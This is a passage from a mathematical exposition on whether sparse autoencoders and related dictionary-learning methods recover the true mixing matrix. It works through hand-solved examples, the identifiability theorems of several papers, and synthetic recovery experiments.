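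Arora and colleagues then reduced the error by changing the encoder. When their modified algorithm updates column $i$, it keeps $w_i$ and replaces every other row $w_j$ with its component perpendicular to $w_i$. The leak from source $i$ into feature $j$ then tends to zero as $w_i$ approaches $a_i$, and the guaranteed error becomes smaller than any fixed power of $1/n$. The data and the starting point are unchanged, so the larger error came from encoding with the plain transpose. An autoencoder can't use this modification because it has only one encoding matrix, and the modification requires a different one for each of the $m$ columns.

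### Two columns 60 degrees apart

An upper bound cannot show whether the leftover error is real or an artefact of the proof. The error is real in the following case, which can be solved by hand, although no published theorem covers it.

Let $n = m = 2$, and let the mixing matrix have unit columns 60 degrees apart. Each source is active independently with probability $p = 0.05$ and equals 1 when active. The autoencoder has tied weights of unit length and a hard threshold at 0.75. With the true weights, an active feature has an input of 1 or 1.5 and an inactive one has an input of at most 0.5, so the threshold always gives the correct support.

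Measure angles from the line midway between the two true columns, which lie at $\alpha = 30$ degrees on either side of it. Place the learned features at $\varphi$ on either side. If one source is active, the decoder projects a true column onto a learned feature, and the squared error is $\sin^2(\varphi-\alpha)$. If both are active, the data point lies on the midline and has length $2\cos\alpha$. Both features then respond with $2\cos\alpha\cos\varphi$, and the reconstruction has length $4\cos\alpha\cos^2\varphi$. The squared error is

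$$(2\cos\alpha - 4\cos\alpha\cos^2\varphi)^2 = 4\cos^2\alpha\,\cos^2 2\varphi .$$

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the population objective:

$$L(\varphi) = 2p(1-p)\sin^2(\varphi-\alpha) + 4p^2\cos^2\alpha\,\cos^2 2\varphi .$$

The first term is zero when the features point along the true columns. The second is zero when they are perpendicular to each other, because only then does the sum of the two projections reproduce every point in the plane. The minimum is a compromise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

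$$(1-p)\sin(2\varphi - 2\alpha) = 4p\cos^2\alpha\,\sin 4\varphi ,$$

and the solution is $\varphi \approx 33.3$ degrees. The learned features are about 66.6 degrees apart instead of 60, and each is 3.3 degrees from its true column. The loss there is 0.0015, compared with 0.0019 at the truth.

Placing the features symmetrically does not affect this result. When both sources are active, the error depends only on the angle between the two features, and for a given angle the error on single-source samples is smallest when both features deviate equally. A pair of features that produces the wrong support cannot do better, because its error on single-source samples would be too large. The minimum is therefore global. Since the calculation uses the population objective, the estimator is inconsistent.

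The size of the error depends on how often the two sources coincide:

| Probability $p$ that a source is active | Share of non-empty samples with both active | Learned angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 61.5° |
| 0.05 | 2.6% | 66.6° |
| 0.10 | 5.3% | 71.5° |
| 0.20 | 11.1% | 77.9° |

Coincidences are rare at $p = 0.05$, but they have a disproportionate effect because a small rotation away from the truth reduces the error on pairs in proportion to the rotation, while the error on single sources grows only with its square.

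The example does not contradict the recovery theorems, because a coherence of 0.5 is far outside their conditions. The theorems assume nearly perpendicular columns, for which the same effect is much weaker. With a threshold, greater sparsity helps. The bias tends to zero as $p$ does, although it is positive for any fixed $p$. In the linear counterexample of the last section, the wrong dictionary had a better objective value than the true one even with one active source at a time.

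### When the bias disappears

If the true columns are perpendicular, $\alpha$ is 45 degrees and both terms of the objective are zero at $\varphi = \alpha$. There is no crosstalk, and tying the weights does no harm. If the two sources are never active together, the second term drops out and the minimum is again at $\varphi = \alpha$. This agrees with the theorem, in which the leftover is near zero when only one source is active, though such sources are not independent.

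An untied encoder also removes the bias in this example. With decoder $A$ and encoder $A^{-1}$, the encoder row for source 1 is perpendicular to $a_2$ instead of parallel to $a_1$, the code is exactly $s$, and the loss is zero. The bias arises because tied weights use the same vector to write a source into the reconstruction, where the best direction is the source's column, and to read it from the data, where the best direction is perpendicular to the other columns.

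However, untying the weights lets more dictionaries achieve zero reconstruction error. Suppose the true columns $a_1$ and $a_2$ have unit length and are 60 degrees apart. Then $a_1$ and $a_2 - a_1$ also have unit length. With this second pair as the dictionary and its inverse as the encoder, the three possible data points $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_1 + a_2$ have the codes $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. All the non-zero entries clear the threshold and the reconstruction is perfect, but the support is wrong for $a_2$, which has two active features instead of one. The untied autoencoder therefore needs a sparsity penalty, or some other preference for fewer active features, to choose the true dictionary. The tied autoencoder does not need one here, because the wrong pair is not perpendicular and would reconstruct badly.

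Whitening achieves the same result with tied weights if the mean is not subtracted, so that silent sources stay at zero. When there are as many sources as dimensions, whitening makes the columns of the mixing matrix perpendicular, so a tied encoder recovers each source without crosstalk and the loss is zero at the true directions.

Both remedies depend on $m = n$. For an untied encoder to recover source $i$ exactly, its $i$th row must be perpendicular to the column of every source that can be active together with $i$. If any two sources can be active together, that means every other column. In the overcomplete case there are at least $n$ other columns, and they generally span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to them all. Any linear map followed by a threshold therefore leaves some crosstalk among active features.

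If the 60-degree example has a third column on the midline and the sources have random signs, the columns are too close together for any threshold to find the support. Even when an oracle supplies the support, the two outer features of the tied autoencoder are each about 5 degrees from their true columns, to first order in $p$ at $p = 0.05$. The best untied encoder reduces this error to about 0.6 degrees.

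Whitening fails for a different reason. When $m > n$, the whitened columns still overlap, so each one biases the features learned for the others. To first order in $p$, these biases cancel if the whitened columns all have the same length, because the unit-length columns then form a tight frame, but not otherwise. The three whitened columns of the last section have squared lengths $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac56$. With random signs, $p = 0.05$ and the support again given, the feature for the second column is about 0.6 degrees from the truth, and the other two are about 0.3 degrees off.

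## Whether the optimum of a present-day sparse autoencoder is the true dictionary

Researchers now train sparse autoencoders mostly on the activations of neural networks, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) surveys the hypothesis behind this use, which is that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions present. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is $x = As$ with $m > n$ and sparse $s$, which is the overcomplete ICA model except that the sources may not be independent.

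### The L1 and TopK objectives

An L1 sparse autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = Dz + c,$$

and minimises

$$L = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat x - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^m z_j, \qquad \|d_j\| = 1.$$

The decoder $D$ is a separate $n$ by $m$ matrix, and its columns $d_j$ are the estimate of $A$. The columns have unit length for the same reason that sparse coding limits column length. Some implementations instead multiply each $z_j$ in the penalty by the length of $d_j$. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this leaves the optima unchanged apart from scale.

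A TopK sparse autoencoder computes $W(x-c)$, keeps the $k$ largest entries, sets the rest to zero and trains on the squared error with no penalty.

The most important difference between both designs and RICA is the threshold, which removes the crosstalk that made RICA fail even with one source active at a time. In the earlier example of four columns in the plane at 45-degree spacing, with positive sources, a TopK autoencoder with $k=1$ and the true weights reconstructs every sample perfectly, and no other dictionary of four features can. A duplicated basis would miss two of the four directions. With two or more active sources, however, the crosstalk among the active features remains.

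The biases let the network handle sources with a non-zero mean. RICA needs centred data, and centring turns the zeros of a non-negative source into negative values. The decoder bias $c$ can absorb the mean instead, so inactive sources keep a code of zero. The encoder bias $b$ sets the activation threshold, but a ReLU also subtracts it from every active code.

Untied weights remove the bias that tied weights cause when $m = n$, but they also allow wrong dictionaries to reach zero reconstruction error. One example is the pair $a_1$ and $a_2 - a_1$, when the true columns $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 60 degrees apart. The L1 penalty rules out this pair, because the codes for the points $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_1 + a_2$ sum to 1, 2 and 3 under it but to 1, 1 and 2 under the true pair. TopK with $k=2$ doesn't distinguish between the two pairs, since neither needs more than two features.

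Non-negative codes fix the sign of each column and set negative crosstalk to zero. They suit non-negative sources, but a source that takes both signs needs two features with opposite directions. Dorrell solves the one-dimensional case exactly. For weak penalties, the optimum uses one feature if the variable is at its lowest value more than half the time, and two opposite features otherwise. A Laplace source, the standard example in ICA, therefore needs two features, so an autoencoder with $m$ features can represent only half the columns of a model with $m$ Laplace sources.

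The L1 penalty also shrinks the codes. If one source of size $s$ is active and its column is correct, the best code minimises $\lambda(s-z)^2 + z$, which gives

$$z = \max\!\Big(s - \frac{1}{2\lambda},\ 0\Big).$$

At $\lambda = 5$, every code is 0.1 too small, and a source that never exceeds 0.1 never gets a feature. When only one source is active, this shrinkage changes only the size of the code, so the column can still point in the correct direction. TopK avoids the shrinkage entirely.

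### Recovery when the sources are extremely sparse

The simplest of these networks to analyse has ReLU units, tied weights, no biases and no penalty. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study its population objective,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|As - W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(WAs)\|^2,$$

for non-negative, independent and identically distributed sources, each active with probability $p$. They count the features as fully recovered only if the code equals $s$, up to order and extra zeros. This is a stricter standard than recovering $A$.

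Their positive result is that, in the limit $p \to 0$, $W = A^\top$ is optimal and the code equals $s$ if no two columns of $A$ have a positive inner product. When $p$ is tiny, almost every non-empty sample has one active source. For $x = s_ia_i$, feature $i$ responds with $s_i$ because the columns have unit length. Every other feature receives a negative or zero input, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect.

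At most $2n$ non-zero vectors in $n$ dimensions can have no positive pairwise inner products, so the theorem covers no dictionary with more than twice as many features as dimensions. Autoencoders for language models often have more than that. The theorem also concerns the limit $p \to 0$, in which the data distribution changes, whereas consistency concerns a fixed distribution as $N$ grows. For a fixed $p$, some samples have two active sources however large $N$ becomes, and the theorem does not determine their effect.

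Cui and colleagues also claim that, when the autoencoder has exactly $m$ features, $A^\top$ is the only minimiser in this limit, up to the order of the features. Their proof derives this for the 2 by 2 identity matrix and then extends it to every $A$. The extension fails for a dictionary they allow, whose four columns are two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane and their negatives. As the last section showed, any orthonormal basis and its negatives reconstruct all data perfectly, so every rotation of this dictionary has zero loss.

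According to a further theorem, which does not assume extreme sparsity, $A^\top$ is a minimiser at every $p$ if the columns that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. But the proof shows only that the average error vector is zero at $W = A^\top$. This is not enough to establish a minimum, because the gradient weights each sample's error by its code.

Three columns 120 degrees apart show the difference. When sources 1 and 2 are both active with size 1, each feature responds with 0.5, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Samples with one active source have no error. Lengthening the rows of $W$ slightly therefore adds almost no error on single sources and reduces the error on pairs. For sources that equal 1 with probability 0.1, the best multiple of $A^\top$ has rows about 1.3 per cent longer than those of $A^\top$. If the autoencoder has a fourth feature,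 the optimal directions are also wrong, because two opposite pairs then reach zero loss and the three true columns do not.

The warning about codes still holds. With the three columns above and $s = (0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$, the true weights give the code $(0.3, 0, 0)$. Sources 2 and 3 have vanished, and source 1 has lost more than half its value. In another example, columns 2 and 3 are opposite, and $s = (0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$, so the strongest source looks weaker than source 1. Opposite columns are parallel in the sense of the identifiability theorem, and the data depend on $s_2$ and $s_3$ only through $s_2 - s_3$, so no encoder could have recovered both values in this example.

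Sparsity makes such losses rare. Shi and colleagues describe the same arrangement of two features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, the share of each feature's variance that a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero, while every linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained. RICA's code is linear, so it has this limitation at any sparsity.

To improve recovery at moderate sparsity, Cui and colleagues multiply the error in each data coordinate by a weight $\gamma_i$. Their reasoning starts from the fact that, at $W = A^\top$, the reconstruction error is $A(s-z)$. Its square differs from the error in the sources by

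$$\|A(s-z)\|^2 - \|s-z\|^2 = (s-z)^\top(A^\top A - I)(s-z).$$

Weighting the coordinates replaces $A^\top A$ with $A^\top\Gamma^2A$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights $\gamma_i$. Smaller weights on coordinates that mix many features reduce the interference terms.

No weights can close this gap in the overcomplete case, because $A^\top\Gamma^2A$ has rank at most $n$ and the identity has rank $m$. The comparison also fixes $W = A^\top$, but a weighted loss generally has its minimum elsewhere. Cui and colleagues simulated 200 features in 20 dimensions and found that the weighted autoencoder had a lower error in the source values when the sources were not very sparse. They did not measure the angles between learned and true columns in these simulations, so the result does not show that weighting improves the estimate of $A$.

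### L1 dictionary learning with perfect codes

To separate the faults of the objective from those of the encoder, we can remove the encoder and give each sample the code that minimises the L1 loss. This idealised benchmark is the sparse coding problem described earlier, whose theory predates that of sparse autoencoders. Gribonval and Schnass (2010) derived local optimality conditions for it when the dictionary is a basis. Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of ℓ1-Minimization Dictionary Learning*, gave a condition that is sufficient and almost necessary for the true dictionary to be a local minimum.

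A condition of this kind is easy to derive for square $A$ and very large $\lambda$. The objective is then $\mathbb{E}\|D^{-1}x\|_1$ over dictionaries with unit columns. Suppose the sources are independent with random signs and equal mean size $\kappa = \mathbb{E}|s_j|$, and each is active with probability $p$. Turn the columns of $D$ slightly away from $A$, so that code $i$ picks up a small multiple $v_j$ of each other source $j$. When source $i$ is silent, which happens with probability $1-p$, its code should be zero and instead has size $|\sum_j v_js_j|$. When source $i$ is active, the random signs cancel the pickup on average. The turn can also save something, because a column that turns away from its neighbours needs a shorter code for its own source, by an amount proportional to the cosines $\cos\theta_{ij}$. The true dictionary is a strict local minimum if the cost always exceeds the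 saving, that is, if

$$\kappa\,\Big|\sum_{j\neq i}v_j\cos\theta_{ij}\Big| \;<\; (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\Big|\sum_{j\neq i}v_js_j\Big|$$

for every $i$ and every non-zero $v$. It is not a local minimum if the inequality reverses for some $v$.

With two columns the condition reduces to $|\cos\theta| < 1-p$. Columns 60 degrees apart are a local minimum whenever each source is active less than half of the time. For more columns and sources whose active values are Gaussian, the earlier argument about random scales shows that the expectation on the right is at least $\kappa\|v\|$, so it is enough that

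$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j\neq i}\cos^2\theta_{ij}} < 1-p \quad\text{for every } i.$$

Under these conditions the minimum lies exactly at $A$ for a fixed, positive $p$. In the tied autoencoder of the last section, a small rotation raised the loss on single sources too little to prevent a bias. Here the absolute value has a kink at zero, so this increase is proportional to the rotation, and it outweighs the decrease on pairs if $p$ is small enough.

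The same reasoning extends to overcomplete dictionaries. If only source $i$ is active and its column has turned slightly, an exact reconstruction must also use other columns, and the total code rises in proportion to the turn. Such samples occur with a probability of order $p$. Samples with several active sources, for which the turn may lower the total code, have a probability of order $p^2$. $A$ is therefore a strict local minimum for small enough $p$, provided that the sources are equally frequent and the columns are unit vectors that span the space, with no two parallel. This calculation assumes noiseless data and very large $\lambda$. *Sparse and Spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2015) analyses dictionary learning with noise and outliers.

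At finite $\lambda$ the shrinkage of the codes smooths out the kink, and a small bias returns. For the same two columns 60 degrees apart, with non-negative codes and sources that equal 1 with probability 0.05, the nearest minimum at $\lambda = 5$ has each feature about 0.18 degrees from its true column. The features lean towards each other because that brings them closer to the sum of the two columns. The tied autoencoder was 3.3 degrees off in the opposite direction.

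Local recovery doesn't make $A$ the global minimum, and when sources are active at unequal frequencies, even local recovery can fail. Suppose the three columns of $A$ lie at 0, 60 and 45 degrees, and each source equals 1 when active. The first two sources are each active 10 per cent of the time and the third 1 per cent. Codes are non-negative and $\lambda$ is very large. The first two sources coincide about as often as the third is active at all, so a feature aligned with their sum lowers the average total code more than one aligned with the third source. Moving the third column from 45 to 30 degrees lowers this average from 0.2086 to 0.2075, and it falls from the start of the move. Reconstruction remains perfect throughout. The population objective is therefore lower at a wrong dictionary, even though the mixing matrix is identifiable and the codes are optimal.

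The optimal codes are not the true sources in this example either. When sources 1 and 2 are active together, the true code has a loss of 2, but a code that uses columns 1 and 3 of the true dictionary has a loss of 1.86.

### What optimality implies for the dictionary

Dorrell studies the same benchmark, with non-negative codes, but without assuming that any true sources exist. He asks which dictionaries could be optimal for a given data set. From a first-order analysis of small changes to the codes, he derives a condition that connects the angle between two features to how their codes occur together. For two features it reduces to

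$$1 - \frac{\max(z_2 \mid z_1=0)}{\bar z_2} \;\leq\; \cos\theta_{12} \;\leq\; 1 - \frac{\min(z_2 \mid z_1=0)}{\bar z_2},$$

where $\bar z_2$ is the average of $z_2$ over all samples and the maximum and minimum run over the samples in which feature 1 is off. For larger dictionaries, the cosines between one feature and all the others must jointly satisfy a similar constraint.

Independent sparse sources satisfy the two-feature condition. When source 1 is inactive, source 2 ranges from zero to its maximum, and if source 2 is active at most half of the time, its maximum is at least twice its average. The lower bound is then at most $-1$ and the upper bound is exactly 1, which permits any angle. The condition therefore never rules out the true dictionary of such a model, but it is only necessary for an optimum, so meeting it does not show that the true dictionary is one.

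Now suppose the features are dependent, with feature 1 being "dog" and feature 2 being "labrador", which is never active without "dog". Then $z_2 = 0$ whenever $z_1 = 0$, and both bounds equal 1, so the two features could both belong to an optimal dictionary only if they had the same direction. Otherwise, an optimal dictionary has to replace them with features that are never active together. It can have one feature per breed, or a "dog" feature that switches off for labradors. Researchers had already observed both patterns in trained autoencoders and called them feature splitting and feature absorption. In Dorrell's account, both follow from the objective alone, so a network may well represent "dog" and "labrador" by two directions that no optimal L1 dictionary would contain together.

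Dorrell tested the condition on an L1 autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Among 3,700 features, or about 14 million ordered pairs, he found no violations on the training distribution, but he found violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The test can therefore detect that a dictionary no longer fits its data, but it would not detect a wrong dictionary that is optimal.

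Choosing the dictionary's width is a further problem when $m$ is unknown. In the 60-degree example, a sample with both sources active has length 1.73. Representing it with two features gives an L1 penalty of 2, while a single extra feature along the sum gives a penalty of 1.73. A dictionary trained with an L1 penalty will therefore use a spare feature for the combination, even though the two sources are independent. Dorrell shows that a very wide dictionary has a global optimum with one feature for every separate ray of data from the decoder bias. He also shows that another feature can lower the loss whenever some sample has a residual longer than $1/(2\lambda)$. Adding features beyond the true number thus moves the optimum away from $A$, and more data do not correct this.

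### The cost of a one-layer encoder

A real sparse autoencoder must compute its codes with one matrix and a threshold. The optimal code is harder to compute. When the set of active features is $S$ and all their codes are positive, it is

$$z_S = (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}\Big(D_S^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\mathbf 1\Big),$$

where $D_S$ contains the columns in $S$. The inverse removes the crosstalk among the active features, and it changes with $S$. A one-layer encoder uses the same row $w_i$ for feature $i$ whichever features accompany it, so, as the last section showed, it generally cannot remove all of this crosstalk when $m > n$.

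In the example with three columns 120 degrees apart, the data point with true sources $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$ equals $0.4a_1 + 0.2a_2$ exactly. A good solver would therefore return $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, but the tied encoder returned $(0.3, 0, 0)$. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) call this shortfall the amortisation gap, and prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that sparse autoencoders have one. Amortising inference means training one fast function for all samples instead of solving an optimisation problem for each.

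The gap between linear decoding and sparse optimisation widens with the number of active sources. Shi and colleagues compare how many dimensions different decoders need to recover every combination of $k$ active sources. The number grows nearly as $k^2$ for a single linear map, but only in proportion to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor, for sparse optimisation with a suitable $A$. With 40 active sources, $k^2$ is 1,600, about twice the 768 dimensions of a small language model's activations.

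Errors in the codes carry over to the dictionary. For fixed codes, zero biases and no limit on column length, the decoder that minimises the squared error is

$$D = A + A\,\mathbb{E}[(s-z)z^\top]\;\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]^{-1}.$$

The estimate is right only if the code errors are uncorrelated with the codes, or if multiplication by $A$ cancels the correlation. Crosstalk among active features is generally correlated with the codes, since feature 1 overshoots exactly when feature 2 is also active. Training the encoder and decoder together can reduce the bias without removing it, as in the last section's example with three columns in the plane.

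Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the gap on noiseless synthetic data with 768 dimensions, 4,096 random columns and 40 active sources of either sign. They trained autoencoders from different random seeds and matched their features. With a one-layer encoder that keeps the 40 entries of largest absolute value, matched columns had an average cosine of 0.94, but the features active in both runs made up only 49 per cent of those active in either. Recomputing the codes with the same dictionaries by orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that adds one column at a time, raised this overlap to 91 per cent, so most of the disagreement about which features were active came from the encoder.

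They then replaced the encoder with one that makes five passes:

$$z^{(t)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}_k\big(Sz^{(t-1)} + W(x-c)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0.$$

AbsTopK keeps the $k$ entries of largest absolute value with their signs, and $S$ is a learned $m$ by $m$ matrix. If $W = D^\top$ and $S = I - D^\top D$, each pass adds $D^\top(x - c - Dz)$ to the current code $z$, which corrects the code using the error in the last reconstruction. Combined with a penalty on the dictionary, described below, this encoder reduced the mean squared error from 0.32 to 0.001. The overlap of the supports and the average cosine between matched columns both rose above 0.99. The penalty alone had changed almost nothing on these data.

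### Agreement between training runs

Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the features. This is a property of the fitted models, whereas identifiability in ICA is a property of the data's distribution. If training is consistent for $A$, two runs must agree because both converge to $A$. But runs can also agree on a wrong dictionary. The tied autoencoder that learned columns 66.6 degrees apart instead of 60 would give that same wrong answer on every successful run.

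Their first theorem shows that even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. For $k=2$, let the dictionary contain $e_1$, $e_2$ and the normalised vectors $e_1 + \tfrac12e_2$ and $\tfrac12e_1 + e_2$. The first two columns span the plane, and so do the last two, so two continuous encoders can use different supports and have the same reconstruction error. The general construction puts all columns in a $k$-dimensional subspace. It proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them.

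The restricted isometry property excludes such cases. A dictionary has this property at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \leq \|Dz\|^2 \leq (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$, so that any small group of columns is nearly orthogonal. Checking all groups is infeasible for large $m$. Nelson and colleagues require the inequality only for groups that the data produce, namely the union of the supports of two independent samples. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. Eighty random columns in 768 dimensions typically satisfy it with $\delta$ about 0.75.

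To encourage the property in training, they add a penalty on the eigenvalues $\nu_i$ of $D_S^\top D_S$, which for unit columns works out as

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}(\nu_i - 1)^2 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\neq j \in S}\cos^2\theta_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side is the L2 cost from RICA, restricted to the features in $S$. In practice $S$ contains the $2k$ features with the largest responses before the threshold. Unlike the full set of $m$ features, these $2k$ features can all be perpendicular to one another when $2k \leq n$. A duplicated pair inside $S$ therefore always has a higher penalty than a perpendicular pair, which removes the ties that let RICA keep a repeated basis. The penalty still applies to pairs of true columns that are not perpendicular, so it can bias the estimate as the angle penalties discussed earlier can.

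Under this property, two autoencoders with small enough reconstruction error must nearly agree. The theorem also needs assumptions about the codes:

- For every feature $i$, some pairs of samples have only $i$ in common, and for every two features, some pairs of samples have disjoint supports with one feature in each. Nelson and colleagues call this sufficient richness.
- Within each support, the values of the codes must vary in all $k$ directions, with a probability density bounded below on some region.
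- The data are bounded, and the codes are the least-squares solution for their support.

The assumption about variation replaces an earlier one that Nelson and colleagues found too weak when they formalised the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The proof starts from the fact that all samples with the same support lie near one $k$-dimensional subspace. Both autoencoders reconstruct these samples well, so each must have a support whose features span nearly the same subspace. Richness guarantees two supports that share only feature $i$, and their subspaces intersect only in the line along feature $i$. The second autoencoder must therefore have a feature close to that line. The difference between matched columns is at most proportional to $\epsilon$, the largest reconstruction error on any sample.

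With $k = 40$ and $\delta = 0.75$, the theorem applies only if $\epsilon$ is at most about 0.001 times a constant that measures how much the codes vary within a support. The error bound must hold for every sample, so a low average error is not enough.

One can turn this into a statement about $A$, although Nelson and colleagues do not claim one. Their proof compares two sparse decompositions of the same data and makes no use of how either arose. If every sample has exactly $k$ active sources, and $A$ and $s$ satisfy the same assumptions, the true decomposition can play the part of the second autoencoder. Any autoencoder that meets the conditions with $\epsilon$ close to zero then has a dictionary close to $A$. (Independent sources do not always have exactly $k$ active, so this is a slightly different model from ICA.)

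A one-layer encoder cannot meet those conditions for such data when $k \geq 2$ and the columns that occur together with each source span the space. Its codes would have to approach the true sources as $\epsilon$ fell to zero, but crosstalk that the encoder cannot remove prevents this. The argument does not apply to the five-pass encoder, because its successive corrections can depend on the support.

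## Recovery experiments on synthetic data with a known mixing matrix

When we generate synthetic data as $x = As$, we know $A$ and can measure how far a trained dictionary is from $A$. We can also simulate problems that are too large for us to work out the minima of the population objective by hand.

### Scoring an estimate against the true matrix

The columns of a learned dictionary have arbitrary order and signs, so they must be matched to the true columns before scoring. Livezey and colleagues compute the absolute cosine between every true column and every learned one. They pair the two columns with the largest value, set both aside and repeat until none are left. The error is the median angle between paired columns. They divide it by the median angle between learned matrices and unrelated true matrices of the same kind, so that 0 is perfect recovery and 1 is chance.

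The division matters because the closest of 64 random directions in 32 dimensions is typically about 64 degrees from a given column, not 90.

The median can hide a partial failure, because if 33 of 64 columns match exactly, the score is 0 however far off the other 31 are. Other studies count a true column as recovered when some learned column has a cosine of at least 0.95 or 0.90 with it, which allows errors of up to 18 or 26 degrees. The tied autoencoder from an earlier section would pass both tests, even though its features were each 3.3 degrees off with unlimited data.

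A poor score shows that a procedure failed with a particular data set, starting point and optimiser. Consistency does not follow from a good score, because $N$ is finite and the remaining error might level off above zero. An experimenter would look for consistency by holding $A$ fixed and checking whether the error keeps falling as $N$ grows. Livezey and colleagues used $N = 10mn$ samples (20,480 for 64 columns in 32 dimensions), so their $N$ grew only when the matrix did.

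When recovery fails, two checks help to tell whether the problem is the objective or the optimisation. The experimenter can first compare the loss at $A$ with the loss at the learned dictionary on a large fresh sample. If the learned dictionary has the lower loss, the problem is the objective. If $A$ has the lower loss but training from other starting points ends elsewhere, the problem is the optimiser. The second check is to start training at $A$. If training moves far away, $A$ is not a local minimum.

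### Linear methods against sparse coding

Livezey and colleagues generated 32-dimensional data. For each sample they drew $m$ values from a Laplace distribution, set all but $k$ of them to zero and multiplied the result by a true mixing matrix of low coherence. They tested score matching, sparse coding and linear methods that combined the usual sparsity penalty with one of the angle penalties already described, including RICA's L2 penalty. They ran every method from ten random starts. They also varied the sparsity weight for every method except score matching, which has no weight to tune. Their $\lambda$ multiplies the sparsity penalty, so it corresponds to the reciprocal of the $\lambda$ used here.

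With twice as many columns as dimensions and $k = 12$, every method recovered the matrix well at some sparsity weight. The L2 cost and score matching were slightly worse than the rest. Away from the best weights, sparse coding deteriorated abruptly and the linear methods more gradually.

As columns were added with $k$ held at 12, the L2 cost stopped recovering the matrix at a lower overcompleteness than the L4, Coulomb and random-prior penalties, which were nearly indistinguishable from one another. Score matching also worked over a narrower range. With enough columns, every linear method failed, but sparse coding still recovered the matrix. With 64 columns and varying $k$, sparse coding did well throughout, while the linear methods improved as the number of active sources increased. The linear methods did clearly worse than sparse coding at $k = 6$ or with three times as many columns as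 dimensions.

Sparse coding succeeded on the same samples, so the data contained enough information about $A$, and the linear methods failed to use it. The comparisons at different $k$ and $m$ also use each method's best sparsity weight, which Livezey and colleagues could identify because they knew the true $A$. An analyst with real recordings doesn't know $A$ and can't choose the weight this way.

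The test matrices also favour the angle penalties. They were generated by minimising the soft coherence cost, so their columns are already spread out much as the penalties would spread them without data. The penalties therefore pull correct columns only slightly off target here, whereas in an earlier example this pull made the L4 estimate 7 degrees wrong. The near-tie among the repaired penalties may therefore not hold for more coherent matrices.

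### Why more active sources help a linear method

Livezey and colleagues call the effect of $k$ counterintuitive. A non-linear method has to identify which sources are active, which gets easier as $k$ falls. A linear method does no such search, and it works better when $k$ is large because of how crosstalk enters the penalty, an effect one can derive directly.

Let the columns of $A$ have unit length and equally frequent sources, let $u$ be the direction of one learned feature, and write $c_j = u^\top a_j$. If one source is active at a time, the absolute-value penalty on the feature is proportional to

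$$\sum_{j=1}^m |c_j|.$$

As $u$ turns, each term follows the absolute value of a cosine curve, which bends downwards everywhere except at its kinks, where it is zero. A sum of such curves can have a local minimum only at a kink. For $u$ to be a local minimum against turns in every direction, it must be perpendicular to $n-1$ linearly independent columns of $A$ (31 in this experiment). In a typical overcomplete matrix, no two columns are perpendicular. The sparsity penalty therefore has no local minimum at a true column, and minimizing it moves every correct feature away from its column. The earlier example, in which rotating three correct features by 30 degrees lowered the penalty, is the two-dimensional case.

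If many sources are active, the output $y = \sum_j c_js_j$ is a sum of many terms and comes closer to a Gaussian. For a symmetric, nearly Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathbb{E}|y| \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\Big(1 - \frac{\kappa}{24}\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. For independent sources of equal variance, $\kappa$ is proportional to $\sum_j c_j^4 / (\sum_j c_j^2)^2$. When the columns form a tight frame, $\sum_j c_j^2$ and $\sigma$ are the same in every direction, so the penalty is lowest where the sum of the fourth powers is largest.

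Taking fourth powers almost eliminates the crosstalk. Suppose the absolute cosine between $a_i$ and each of the other 63 columns is 0.126, the Welch bound for this size. At $u = a_i$, the correct source contributes 1 to either sum. The other 63 contribute 7.9 to the sum of absolute values but 0.016 to the sum of fourth powers. With this spacing and Laplace sources, the penalty is lower at a true column than at an average direction, by about 2 per cent when $k = 1$ and about 8 per cent when $k = 12$.

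The argument uses the true distribution of the data and no optimiser, so the failure at small $k$ comes from the objective. The argument also explains why changing the angle penalty extended the range of the linear methods only modestly, since no angle penalty can correct a wrong rotation. Livezey and colleagues did not vary the shape of the sparsity penalty, but they suggest doing so in future work.

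### Small gradients and low losses

Rangamani and colleagues used synthetic data to test their theorem that the gradient of a tied ReLU autoencoder is negligible near $A$. They generated $A$ with $m$ random unit columns in 100 dimensions, for $m$ from 256 to 4,096, and 5,000 samples with non-zero sources between 1 and 10. They averaged the size of the gradient over 200 random points at a fixed distance from $A$, but did not train an autoencoder on these data.

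The number of active sources was $k = m^p$, with $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1. This gives values between about 1.1 and 2.3, so the test covers samples with one or two active sources. At $p = 0.01$, the average gradient fell from 0.0137 at $m = 256$ to 0.0006 at $m = 4{,}096$. Rangamani and colleagues note that these values are of the same order as $k/m$, which fell from 0.0041 to 0.0003, and take this as agreement with the theorem.

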